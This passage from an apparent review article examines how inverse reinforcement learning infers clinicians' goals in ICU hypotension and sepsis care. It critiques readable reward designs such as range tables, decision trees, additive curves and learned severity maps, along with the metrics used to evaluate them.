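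Restricting the features also narrows the choice of weights. Bica and colleagues' counterfactual reward uses only the predicted next values, while a shaping term also needs the current ones, so this form mostly excludes shaping. The weights become easier to identify, but only because the designer has assumed that doctors value just the condition a patient reaches and not the improvement as well.

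Some statements hold without such restrictions. In the two-state example, rewards A and B assign different values to normal pressure, but an unnecessary dose lowers the reward by 0.2 under both. The shaping term depends only on the patient's state before and after the action, so it is identical for two actions that lead from the same state to the same result, and the difference in reward between them does not change. An explanation based on such comparisons ("if the outcome is the same, less drug is better") is narrower than a list of priorities but much easier to defend.

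### Comparing care between groups of patients

Some researchers hope to use inferred rewards to detect unequal treatment. *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposed learning a reward for sepsis care and then examining whether treatment policies differ by gender and by race or ethnicity. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) set out a fuller plan in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*. They train a model on the care of one group, apply it to the patients of another and compare its recommendations with the treatment those patients received. Their data cover 9,306 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 patients from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England.

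So far they report results only for *behavioural cloning*, which predicts the clinician's action directly from the patient's state and involves no reward. For 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, the model reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They leave the IRL results and the measured differences between groups to future work. In plots of the raw doses, women generally received less vasopressor than men and similar amounts of fluid for most of the stay. Those plots don't adjust for how ill the patients were, so they can't show whether comparable patients received different care.

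Adding inferred weights to such a study would be risky. Even if two hospitals treated ventilated patients identically, a program could return the published list of seven weights for one and the equivalent list for the other. An auditor would then report that the second hospital gives more than thirteen times as much weight to patients going back on the ventilator. The inferred weights could also be the same for two groups of patients when one receives worse care, for example if doctors miss warning signs more often in that group because nobody recorded them.

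Shaped versions of a reward give the same policy in any population, but rewards that split the weight differently between correlated features can fit one group of patients equally well and still give different policies in another. Suppose a reward learned from patients in septic shock favours vasopressors when platelets are low. For cancer patients with normal blood pressure whose platelets are low from chemotherapy, it would recommend a drug they don't need. A reward that put the weight on blood pressure instead could have fitted the septic shock patients just as well, and it would not recommend vasopressors for the cancer patients. The apparent gap between recommended and actual care for the cancer patients would then come from the choice of reward.

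Comparing intent between groups would need at least the same features, units and scale for every group, a shared convention for the potential $\Phi$, and a posterior for each group to show whether the difference exceeds the uncertainty. Asking whether patients in the same recorded condition receive the same treatment is more direct and requires none of this. Behavioural cloning can address that question, although unrecorded differences between the groups can make this comparison misleading too.

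## Rewards over ranges of vital signs and laboratory values

A weighted sum cannot express a normal range. If blood pressure has a single weight, a rise from 120 to 130 mmHg adds as much reward as a rise from 50 to 60, which matters far more to the patient. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) instead divides each measurement into low, medium and high and assigns a reward to every combination, such as low blood pressure with little urine and a fast heart rate. It uses these categories because the intensivists interviewed for the paper tended to think in discrete terms, judging a blood pressure as either acceptable or concerning. A doctor can read the combinations one at a time and object to the reward for any of them.

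Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez wanted to know what clinicians aim for when they treat hypotension (low blood pressure), because doctors disagree on how to apply the existing guidelines. The data cover 16,502 MIMIC-III patients over age 15, each with 6 to 360 hours of records in half-hour steps. Each step has 18 measurements and 18 markers showing which measurements are new, and each patient has 11 fixed entries, such as age and severity scores at admission. The actions are the usual 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. Patients didn't need to have low blood pressure to be included, so many of them needed little treatment for it.

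### Training a reward against simulated care

The method builds on adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It trains two models against each other. One is a policy that treats simulated patients. The other, the *discriminator*, receives single steps of care (a state $s$, a treatment $a$ and the next state $s'$) and estimates the probability that a step comes from the real records:

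$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the present policy would choose that treatment, and $f$ is a function that the program learns. The discriminator's output then defines the reward for the policy:

$$R=\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Suppose the policy gives low-dose norepinephrine to 20% of patients in a certain state, and $f$ for that step is −0.5. Then $D$ is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.20) = 0.75, so the step looks more like real care than simulated care, and the policy receives a reward of +1.11. The policy therefore chooses this dose more often. If $f$ stays the same, the reward reaches zero when the policy gives the dose to 61% of such patients, because $D$ is then 0.5. In practice, the program also keeps updating $f$ on new simulated care. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer distinguish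 the policy's care from the clinicians'.

Fu and colleagues could run every new policy in a simulator, but Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had only hospital records. To simulate each step, their program finds the most similar recorded states in which clinicians gave the same treatment and uses the state that followed one of them. This keeps simulated patients in conditions that real patients experienced. But when too few similar patients received the treatment, the program widens the search or uses the closest alternative treatment, so a simulated patient can respond to a dose that the policy didn't give. The method can also make high doses look less effective than they are, because patients who receive them are often sicker in ways that the measurements miss.

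The lookup works best for familiar care, so training starts from a policy that imitates the clinicians. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also replaced the discriminator's usual loss function with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which made training more stable.

The reward becomes readable because $f$ splits into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The function $g$ scores the patient's condition, and $h$ supplies a shaping term. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so $h$ can be as complicated as training requires while a doctor reads only $g$. Many rewards fit the same care, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez use this freedom to choose one that people can read. They acknowledge that other readable rewards might fit as well.

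Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ matches the true reward, up to a constant, if every treatment has a fully predictable effect and the true reward depends only on the state. Neither condition holds in intensive care. The same dose has different effects on similar patients, and doctors care about the dose itself. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez describe an intensivist who wants to raise the blood pressure but keep the dose low, because too much of the drug can cause shock. Since $g$ depends only on the patient's condition, it can't include a penalty for the dose itself, and can reflect the harm of a high dose only if that harm shows up in the measurements.

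### One value for each combination of ranges

For $g$, the program uses a neural decision tree, a design from *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Morillo and Hospedales, 2018). An ordinary decision tree splits patients with yes-or-no tests, such as whether lactate is above 2 mmol/L. Shifting that cut-off slightly usually leaves all patients on the same side, so a program that learns by small adjustments has no indication of which way to move it. The neural version makes the boundaries between ranges gradual, so the program can learn the cut-offs and the values together.

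To sort a measurement $x$ into three ranges with cut-points $\beta_1<\beta_2$, it computes three scores:

$$o_1=x,\qquad o_2=2x-\beta_1,\qquad o_3=3x-\beta_1-\beta_2$$

The score $o_2$ is higher than $o_1$ exactly when $x$ is above $\beta_1$, and $o_3$ is higher than $o_2$ exactly when $x$ is above $\beta_2$. The highest score therefore marks the correct range. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

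$$p_i=\frac{e^{o_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{o_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of blur. As it approaches zero, one range receives the whole share.

Take the invented man with pneumonia, who arrived with a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg and a lactate of 3.0 mmol/L. Suppose the cut-points are 60 and 75 for pressure and 2 and 4 for lactate, and that the program has learned these nine values:

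| | Lactate below 2 | Lactate 2 to 4 | Lactate above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pressure below 60** | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| **Pressure 60 to 75** | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| **Pressure above 75** | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

His pressure gives scores of 62 for low, 64 for medium and 51 for high. At a temperature of 1, these become shares of 12%, 88% and almost 0%. Lactate gives scores of 3, 4 and 3, so its shares are 21%, 58% and 21%. The weight of each cell in the table is its pressure share times its lactate share, and the reward is the weighted average of the nine values.

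That average is −0.07, but a doctor who looked him up in the table would find +0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the middle cell, and the reward is +0.1, as in the table. The table therefore describes the reward accurately only when the temperature is low. The amount of blur also depends on the units, which is a good reason to put all measurements on a common scale first, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did.

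In the table, the effect of one measurement can depend on another. Raising the pressure from medium to high adds 0.4 when lactate is low but only 0.1 when lactate is high. A weighted sum with one weight per measurement would add the same amount for that rise at every lactate level.

### Why the reward has only five features

Each additional measurement triples the number of combinations. Two measurements give 9, five give 243, and all 18 would give $3^{18}$, about 387 million. Even if all 16,502 patients had stayed for the full 360 hours, the records would contain fewer than 12 million half-hour steps. More than 96% of the combinations would have no patients in them, and the rest would still be too many for a doctor to read.

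Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez therefore consulted clinicians and kept five features: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. They also added a penalty on the size of the values,

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{243}|w_i|,$$

which pushes a value towards zero unless it helps to reproduce the clinicians' care. About 73 of the 243 combinations ended up with a non-trivial value.

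A value near zero could mean that clinicians are indifferent to the combination, or that hardly any patients had it and the penalty removed whatever the program would have learned. The penalty also helps to set the zero point, which the clinicians' decisions alone may not determine.

The design also applies the same cut-points to every patient. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), this kind of tree cannot split on the same feature twice along one path, although doing so can be crucial for good performance. An ordinary tree could first separate out patients with very low blood pressure, then apply a second blood pressure cut-point only to patients with high lactate.

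### Agreement with the clinicians

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez held back a fifth of the patients for testing and counted how often each policy chose the same one of the 25 actions as the clinician:

| Policy | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Imitation, the starting point | 73.69% |
| Trained with an unrestricted network as reward | 71.08% |
| Trained with the readable reward | 64.43% |

Both learned rewards led to lower agreement than plain imitation. Learning a reward is meant to show why clinicians act as they do, so a small loss might be acceptable. But the readable reward lowered agreement by another 6.65 percentage points.

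When the policies disagreed with the clinician, they usually matched the clinician's dose of one drug and chose a neighbouring dose of the other. Most of the serious mismatches involved high doses of vasopressors and fluids. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that five features and their cut-points can't capture extreme situations, in which doctors may consider many other factors. Doctors would also most want to know what the program is designed to achieve in those situations.

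As in the ventilation study, a simple rule might also score well, because the clinicians chose some actions far more often than others. The article doesn't report the agreement of a rule that always picked the most common action.

### What an error of 0.8 means

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez tested whether simple rules could also describe the unrestricted reward by fitting an ordinary decision tree to it. The tree had up to 243 leaves, one for each combination in the readable reward. They scaled the unrestricted reward to lie between −1 and 1, and the tree's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.8. They concluded that the unrestricted reward was too complex for simple rules.

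The natural baseline for the tree is to guess the average reward every time, which requires no knowledge of the patients. The error of that guess would be the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1, this is $2/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.58, so an error of 0.8 would be worse than guessing the average.

The constant guess has an error of 0.8 only if most of the rewards lie close to the two ends of the scale, for instance half at −0.8 and half at +0.8. The largest possible standard deviation is 1, with half the rewards at −1 and half at +1, and even then the tree would explain only $1-0.8^2=36\%$ of the variance. The tree therefore explains between 0% and 36% of the variance.

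An ordinary regression tree can't do worse than a constant guess on the data used to fit it, because even a tree with a single leaf makes a constant guess. Either the rewards were bunched near the ends of their range, or the error was measured on patients not used to fit the tree. The article doesn't report the spread of the rewards or which patients the error was measured on. The tree was a poor description in either case, but we can't tell from the error how much better it was than a constant guess.

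A jagged reward also doesn't show that the clinicians' goals are complicated, because it may have a simple equivalent. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found something similar in a standard test problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The goal is simple, and their readable method learned a reward close to the true one, but the unrestricted method learned a jagged one.

### One intensivist reads the values

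Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the readable reward to one practising intensivist and compared its ranges with those that would lead clinicians to intensify treatment. They left out the unrestricted reward because they had no clear way to summarise it.

He recognised the main pattern, in which the reward increases with blood pressure and urine output, and confirmed that vasopressors and fluids are given to raise both. The cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The ranges for heart rate, lactate and creatinine differed from his, which he attributed to the treatments not targeting them, but the reward for all three still changed in the direction he associated with better health.

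He was surprised that the program had put the cut-off for low blood pressure at around 47 mmHg, well below the 65 mmHg that doctors aim for in septic shock. He thought it might still make sense, since a doctor could act at 55 to keep the patient from reaching 47. A policy can indeed learn to treat patients before they reach a range with a low value, but the same argument would justify almost any cut-off below the level at which doctors act, so his answer doesn't show that clinicians see 47 as a boundary. The cut-off also affects what a policy would learn. Apart from the blur at the boundaries, all pressures in the medium range have the same value if the other measurements stay in their ranges, so a policy trained on this reward would gain nothing directly from raising a pressure of 50 to a better level within that range.

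He disagreed with some of the intermediate values, which gave creatinine more weight than blood pressure. He noted that vasopressors and fluids have little effect on creatinine compared with their effect on blood pressure. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that such values may appear because the reward only approximates the clinicians' behaviour.

Chance may also be part of the explanation. When Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez repeated the training, the combinations with values close to −1 or +1 were similar each time, but the order of those in between changed. The intensivist objected to values in this unstable middle range, so he could have objected to different ones after another run.

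Most of the stable part would be familiar to intensivists, who already know that low blood pressure, little urine and a fast heart rate are bad signs together. Difficult decisions tend to involve mixed signs, such as an acceptable blood pressure with a rising lactate, and many of those combinations fall in the middle. Even at the extremes, the details are odd. One of the lowest values belongs to patients with low blood pressure, little urine, a fast heart rate and *medium* lactate and creatinine, although high lactate would normally be a worse sign. Perhaps too few patients had that combination with high lactate for the program to learn a strong value.

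The review shows that a doctor can find specific faults in a reward of this kind, which he could not have done with the unrestricted network. It is weaker evidence that the reward is right, because only one doctor reviewed it, he knew that it came from clinicians' decisions, and he had no other reward to compare it with. A stricter test would be to show several clinicians the learned reward alongside altered versions, for example with the middle values shuffled, and ask them to identify the learned one.

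### The price of readability or of missing features

The drop in agreement from 71.08% to 64.43% could come from either or both of two changes that Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez made at once. The unrestricted network scored the full patient state, while the readable reward used only five features and divided their values into ranges. Testing an unrestricted network with the same five features would separate the two effects. If its agreement also fell to about 64%, the missing features would explain the drop, and if it stayed near 71%, the division into ranges would.

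Results from other data suggest that dividing variables into ranges need not reduce accuracy much. Yang and colleagues compared their neural decision tree with an ordinary neural network on 14 classification tasks. The tree matched or outperformed the network on eight of the ten tasks with 12 or fewer features. For the four tasks with more features, they had to combine ten trees that each used ten randomly chosen features, which they admit makes the model less readable. On one of those four tasks, the combined trees classified 49.0% of cases correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary decision tree.

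Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, address the question more directly, again with hypotension in MIMIC-III. They criticise the restriction to five features and use 29. Their reward is a *generalised additive model*, a sum of separate curves:

$$R=f_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{29}(x_{29})$$

Each curve can bend, so the reward can be high for mid-range blood pressure and low at both extremes. A doctor reads 29 graphs, whereas a full grid of three ranges for each of 29 features would have about 69 trillion cells. The 29 graphs are enough because the reward for one measurement can't depend on another. Unlike in the table above, a better blood pressure adds the same amount of reward whether lactate is low or high.

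Chang and colleagues studied 9,404 intensive care stays in two-hour steps, with 16 possible treatments. They report 74.2% agreement for the curves and 73.8% for an unrestricted network when rewards score the patient's current state, as in the earlier work. In this study, then, the readable curves did no worse than the network. These percentages can't be compared with those of Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez because the patients, time steps and treatments differ.

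Agreement is a poor measure of a reward, so this result does not settle whether the missing features are to blame. In the main version of their method, the reward is applied to predicted outcomes, as in Bica and colleagues' work. In that version, a plain weighted sum reached 74.8% agreement and the curves reached 74.7%. Yet the weighted sum rewarded *rising* lactate and lower systolic pressure, and its policy gave fluids but no vasopressors. The curves gave the highest reward to mean blood pressures between about 65 and 100 and a lower reward once lactate exceeded 2, which is close to a reward that clinicians had designed for the same task. The curves also had faults, including a high reward for a systolic pressure of around 200, and their policy treated patients more often and with higher doses than the clinicians did.

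The agreement came largely from imitation. During the first half of training, Chang and colleagues kept the policy close to one that copies the clinicians, gradually loosening this restriction. Without the restriction, agreement fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also started from an imitation policy, so part of their 64.43% agreement may come from that policy. Training from the same starting policy with a random reward would show how much.

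Missing features, like the unrecorded staffing in the ventilation example, can also distort the meaning of a reward. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a dataset that omits blood pressure, which the doctors knew when they chose between two treatments. Under ordinary IRL, one treatment could appear better and a quarter of the doctors could appear to be making mistakes, when those doctors were responding to the blood pressure. A reward with five features carries a similar risk even when the other measurements are in the records. A doctor who withholds fluid because a patient's oxygen level is falling may be right, but the decision could look like an error under a reward with no term for oxygen.

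### Trees that choose their own splits

A decision tree can add a split only where this improves the fit, so it doesn't need a cell for every combination, and its size depends on how many splits the designer allows. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), Bewley and Lecue learned such trees from comparisons between pairs of behaviours instead of expert decisions. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues found these rewards broadly competitive with neural networks on demanding tasks with many inputs. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) limited trees to 100 leaves. A tree of that size could use all 18 hospital measurements, and each leaf would still be a list of conditions, such as a pressure below 60 with a lactate above 4.

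Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used trees with blurred splits, which can be trained in a single procedure like a neural network. One experiment shows how reading a reward can reveal a fault that testing misses. The task was to balance a pole on a cart without letting the cart leave its track. In the training examples, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The resulting tree had only four leaves, and anyone reading it could see that the reward depended on the pole's angle and set no clear limit on the cart's position.

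A policy trained on this reward still scored between 191 and 200 out of 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started near the edge of the track, the same policy scored about 8, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 172. An unrestricted network had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown could find it only by training a policy and watching that policy fail. A reward learned from hospital records could have a similar fault. If most patients in the records develop low blood pressure before their oxygen level falls, the reward may cover only blood pressure and still agree well with the clinicians.

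Trees did worse on harder tasks. Kalra and Brown tested them on two video games and averaged the middle half of the scores. The best version of the tree reached 29 in one game and 95 in the other, compared with 49 and 255 for a neural network. The best tree scores came from blurred splits, which average the reward over all leaves, as in the example where the blurred reward was −0.07 and the table gave +0.1. A tree used this way is harder to read than one where every case ends in a single leaf, because no single path through it explains the reward.

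The kind of split also affects how easily a clinician can read a tree. Each split in Bewley and Lecue's trees compares one quantity with a threshold, whereas Kalra and Brown's simpler trees split on a weighted sum of all inputs. With 18 hospital measurements, a doctor would have to interpret 18 weights at every split, which is difficult when the measurements are correlated.

Trees are also commonly used to represent policies, and *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) discusses several such methods. A policy tree might show a doctor that the program gives norepinephrine when blood pressure falls below a certain level. Kalra and Brown argue that a reward tree is more useful for checking a program's goals, because a policy tree shows only what triggers each action. A reward can also be used at a hospital that has different drugs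 available, where the old dosing rules would no longer apply.

Size remains a problem for either use. Kalra and Brown found a tree with 16 leaves hard to interpret in a task using images of handwritten digits. Named measurements should be easier to follow than pixels, but the intensivist's reward had about 73 non-trivial values, more than four times the number of leaves in that tree.

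## Rewards computed from a learned map of patient severity

A reward made of ranges or leaves gets long because each way of being ill needs its own value. With a single severity score, each step can be rewarded if the patient becomes less ill, whatever the illness. SOFA is one candidate, but its points are coarse and some depend on treatment. In *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to learn a severity score from records of septic patients. They wanted a systematic source of intermediate rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, a follow-up on sepsis treatment, Nanayakkara (2022) calls existing intermediate rewards mostly ad hoc.

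The network turns a patient state into three numbers, the coordinates of a point inside a ball of radius 1. The centre represents perfect health. Training makes the distance from the centre depend on the risk of death, and the direction depend on which organ system is failing worst. Patients with failing kidneys and patients with failing livers can be equally far from the centre but in different directions.

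Distance and direction on the map both have a clinical meaning, so it looks like a promising compromise between an opaque network and a clinical chart. But the reward uses only the distance, and no one can tell by inspecting the network how it computes that distance from 27 inputs.

### Training on triplets of patient states

The records show who died, but not how high a patient's risk was at hour 20, for example, so the network doesn't have a correct distance to learn from for every hour. Nanayakkara describes the method as semi-supervised contrastive learning, in which some states have labels and the network learns where to put the others partly from which states belong together. The program draws states in sets of three, called triplets, and adjusts the network to reduce three losses, or penalties for misplacing states.

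The *terminal loss* applies at the end of a stay, when the outcome is known. It pushes the states of patients who died outwards and those of patients who recovered towards the centre.

The *contrastive loss* sets the directions. In general, a triplet for this kind of training has an anchor, a second state with the same label as the anchor and a third with a different label. Here the label is the worst-failing organ system. If $\theta_+$ is the angle between the anchor and the matching state, and $\theta_-$ the angle between the anchor and the other one, the textbook form of such a loss is

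$$\max\big(0,\;m+\cos\theta_--\cos\theta_+\big)$$

where $m$ is a margin that the designer chooses. Suppose the anchor and the matching state both have kidney failure and lie 40° apart, the third state has liver failure and lies 60° from the anchor, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is 0.5 + 0.50 − 0.77 = 0.23, so the program adjusts the network to bring the two kidney patients closer together and move the liver patient away. Once the liver patient is 120° away, the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

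The *intermediate loss* covers the hours before the final outcome, which make up nearly all of the data. Those hours have no outcome of their own, so their distances depend on where the network places them between recovery and death. The distance ranks states by severity but isn't a probability, so a distance of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% risk of dying.

### Two rewards based on distance

Write $z_t$ for the patient's point at time $t$ and $\lVert z_t\rVert$ for its distance from the centre. The first reward is proportional to the fall in the squared distance:

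$$r_1=0.375\,\big(\lVert z_t\rVert^2-\lVert z_{t+1}\rVert^2\big)$$

If the patient's squared distance from the centre falls from 0.65 to 0.55, the distance itself falls from about 0.81 to about 0.74, and the reward is 0.375 × 0.10 = 0.0375. If the patient returns to the original distance in the next hour, the reward for that hour is −0.0375.

The second reward is modelled on Raghu and colleagues' SOFA-and-lactate formula. It gives 0.2375 for the same step, more than six times as much. In the paper's equations, it also includes a penalty for high-risk states, but the text describes that penalty as part of the first reward.

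Because the first reward squares the distance, it gives the same movement more weight in a patient near the surface than in one near the centre. A move from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the squared distance by 0.17, almost six times the 0.03 for a move from 0.2 to 0.1. Many clinicians would agree with this priority, which is one of the few features of the reward that a doctor can check in clinical terms without knowledge of the network.

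### Which measurement earned the reward?

Suppose a doctor asks why the program received a reward of 0.0375 for a particular hour. It would be correct to answer that the squared distance fell by 0.10, but distance isn't on the patient's chart. The doctor wants to know whether the blood pressure rose, the creatinine fell or the patient woke up.

Any of these could have produced the same 0.0375, and so could a mixture in which the blood pressure improved a lot while the platelets got worse. The network combines all the inputs, and the reward formula receives only the total. In the SOFA-and-lactate reward, by contrast, each quantity has its own term.

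The map has 27 inputs, and Nanayakkara's follow-up lists the same number of ordinary clinical quantities: age, sex and weight, seven vital signs, twelve laboratory values, the total SOFA score, and separate scores for the liver, kidneys, brain and circulation. Lactate is not on that list. If the map has the same inputs, a fall in lactate can earn reward only through an input that changes with it, such as the anion gap, a blood chemistry value that often rises with lactate.

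Direction doesn't help to explain the reward either. Suppose an invented patient is at the point (0.8, 0.1, 0), where the first axis happens to correspond to the kidneys and the second to the liver. The squared distance from the origin is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. If the kidneys recover while the liver fails, the patient might move to (0.1, 0.8, 0). The squared distance is the same there, so the first reward is zero, even though the patient's position on the map has changed and a doctor would say that one crisis had ended and another had begun.

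One could also change a single input, run the network again and see how far the point moves. This measures the input's effect for one patient at one time. The result is harder to interpret when the effect of blood pressure depends on creatinine, because the share credited to each then depends on which one changes first.

### Predicting death as well with a weighted sum

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested how well the map identifies patients who will die within 12 hours. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen state from the group that dies receives a higher risk score than one chosen randomly from the other group.

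| Predictor | AUROC for death within 12 hours |
|---|---|
| SOFA score | 0.717 |
| Distance from the centre | 0.847 |
| All three coordinates | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression on the 27 named inputs | 0.870 |

The distance is a much better predictor than SOFA, but the comparison favours the map because SOFA is only one of the network's 27 inputs. SOFA is also a 24-hour score, used here to predict an event in the next 12 hours, and a bad value from yesterday can keep it high after a patient has improved.

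The last row, logistic regression, is the more important comparison. This model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. It has no hidden layers, yet it did clearly better than the distance, which is the only part used in the reward. It also did slightly better than the three coordinates, but the gap of 0.007 is too small to show that it is superior. These figures give no reason to use a deep map to score the short-term risk of death.

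A reward based on the regression would also answer the doctor's question. The log-odds of death, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$, are a plain weighted sum, so the reward for lowering them splits exactly into one share per measurement:

$$r=\sum_i w_i\,(x_{t,i}-x_{t+1,i})$$

Here is one step with invented weights:

| Measurement | Before | After | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
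| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 62 | 68 | −0.03 | +0.18 |
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 26 | 24 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| **Total** | | | | **+0.20** |

The doctor can see that most of the reward came from blood pressure and that the kidneys got slightly worse. The weights still have the problems of any weighted sum, and a variable that predicts death well can be a poor target for treatment.

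Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) had already used a reward of this form, but with a network instead of the regression. In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a network with layers of 64 and 32 units to predict mortality and rewarded each drop in the predicted log-odds. They chose log-odds because the probabilities varied over a fairly small range. If the predicted risk falls from 20% to 10%, the reward is 0.81, and if it falls from 2% to 1%, the reward is 0.70, so halving the risk counts about the same for a very sick patient as for a stable one. The rewards stayed between −3 and 3 over more than 186,000 steps, and every one would have been readable if a regression had replaced the network.

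Unlike the regression, the map can still show in one picture how severe a patient's condition is and which organ is mainly responsible. Whether that picture contains anything new depends on how the network identifies the responsible organ.

### Organ scores as both inputs and labels

The contrastive loss uses organ scores to determine which states belong in the same direction, and the network also receives these scores as inputs. The network can therefore satisfy the loss by finding the highest score and placing the patient in the corresponding direction, a rule that could be written in one line of code.

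Patients with kidney failure and patients with liver failure therefore appear on different sides of the ball partly because of how the network was trained. The separation shows that training worked, but not that the network discovered distinct types of sepsis from the vital signs and laboratory values, or that the direction gives a doctor more information than the organ scores already on the chart.

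A fairer test would remove the organ scores from the inputs, retrain the network and check whether patients not used in training still separate by organ. This would still be only a partial test, because the kidney score is largely based on creatinine, which would remain among the inputs, and the network could reconstruct much of the score from it. The brain score would be a better test because it is usually based on a bedside assessment of consciousness, which none of the listed vital signs or laboratory values measures directly. Another option is to test the directions against events not used to create the labels, such as whether the patient later needed dialysis.

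The distance has a milder form of the same problem. The network is trained on deaths rather than on SOFA, but its inputs include SOFA, which gives points for vasopressors. If the network has learned that high scores precede death, starting norepinephrine may move the patient outwards on the map.

### Noise from one hour to the next

A score can rank patients well and still track changes in a single patient unreliably. AUROC mostly reflects large differences between patients, such as that between one with three failing organs and one nearly ready for discharge, whereas the reward depends on the change in score between two consecutive hours of the same stay, which is usually far smaller.

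Nanayakkara and colleagues examined how far patients jump in the ball from one hour to the next, and they describe the resulting difference in risk as noisy. Subtracting one hour's value from another's increases the noise. If the squared distance at each hour has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the difference between two hours has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The fall of 0.10 in the earlier example would then be less than one and a half times the typical error.

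Part of the jumpiness probably comes from Nanayakkara's follow-up filling each gap in the records with the last recorded value. If a patient's creatinine rises steadily over 12 hours but the laboratory measures it only at the start and the end, the filled-in record shows 11 hours without change and then a sudden deterioration. The whole loss of reward then occurs in the last hour and counts against whatever treatment the patient was receiving at that time.

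The errors affect the total reward for the stay less than the hourly rewards, because most of them cancel when the rewards are added up. An error that makes hour 10 look too healthy raises the reward for reaching hour 10 and lowers the reward for leaving it by the same amount. A doctor who looks at the rewards hour by hour sees both of these wrong values.

### What changed the treatment policy

Nanayakkara and colleagues trained treatment policies with and without the intermediate rewards. The states and actions came from the group's earlier system, which Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, had trained on rewards based on SOFA. The policy chooses one of nine actions every hour, combining three levels of fluid with three levels of vasopressor. The share of states in which it advised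 neither drug nor fluid changed a great deal:

| | States without treatment |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on terminal rewards only | 65% |
| Policies trained with the two intermediate rewards | 26.4% and 32.2% |
| Clinicians | 27.8% |

The formula for the first reward makes it unlikely that the program learned from the map to treat patients about as often as doctors do. The following arithmetic isn't in the paper.

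Let $\Phi(s)=-0.375\lVert z\rVert^2$. The first reward is then $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. A pure shaping term, which leaves the best policy unchanged, would be $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, and the discount factor in this study is 0.999. The two differ by

$$(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')=-0.001\times0.375\,\lVert z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

which is at most 0.000375 per hour in size, or 0.054 over a stay of six days. Without discounting, the rewards for a whole stay add up to

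$$0.375\,\big(\lVert z_0\rVert^2-\lVert z_T\rVert^2\big)$$

Both squared distances lie between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 0.375 in either direction. The terminal values are near 15, which makes the first reward at most about 2.5% of the value assigned to survival or death. Treatment can influence the patient's final position but not the position on arrival, so the first reward in effect slightly increases the penalty for ending the stay near the surface of the ball.

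In theory, then, adding the first reward should barely change which policy is best. Something else must explain most of the drop from 65% to 26.4%, and the most obvious candidate is a second change made when the intermediate rewards were added. The reward for survival, which is the same for every patient when only terminal rewards are used, becomes $15(1-d)$, where $d$ is the final distance from the centre, so a patient who leaves in good condition earns more than one who barely survives.

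This change has a much larger effect than the first reward. Suppose a patient will survive either way but ends at distance 0.3 with fluids and 0.4 without them. The two courses earn the same under the old terminal reward, but 10.5 and 9.0 under the altered one, a difference of 1.5. The first reward adds only 0.375 × (0.16 − 0.09) = 0.026 to that difference. Most septic patients in these records survive, so the altered reward separates treatments in many stays where they earned almost the same before.

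The second reward is harder to rule out as a cause of the change, because it gives more for each improvement and includes a penalty that applies whenever a patient is at high risk, which is not a shaping term. Yet the policy trained with it advised no treatment in about the same share of states as the policy trained with the first. If the intermediate rewards had caused the change, two rewards of such different sizes would probably have had more different effects.

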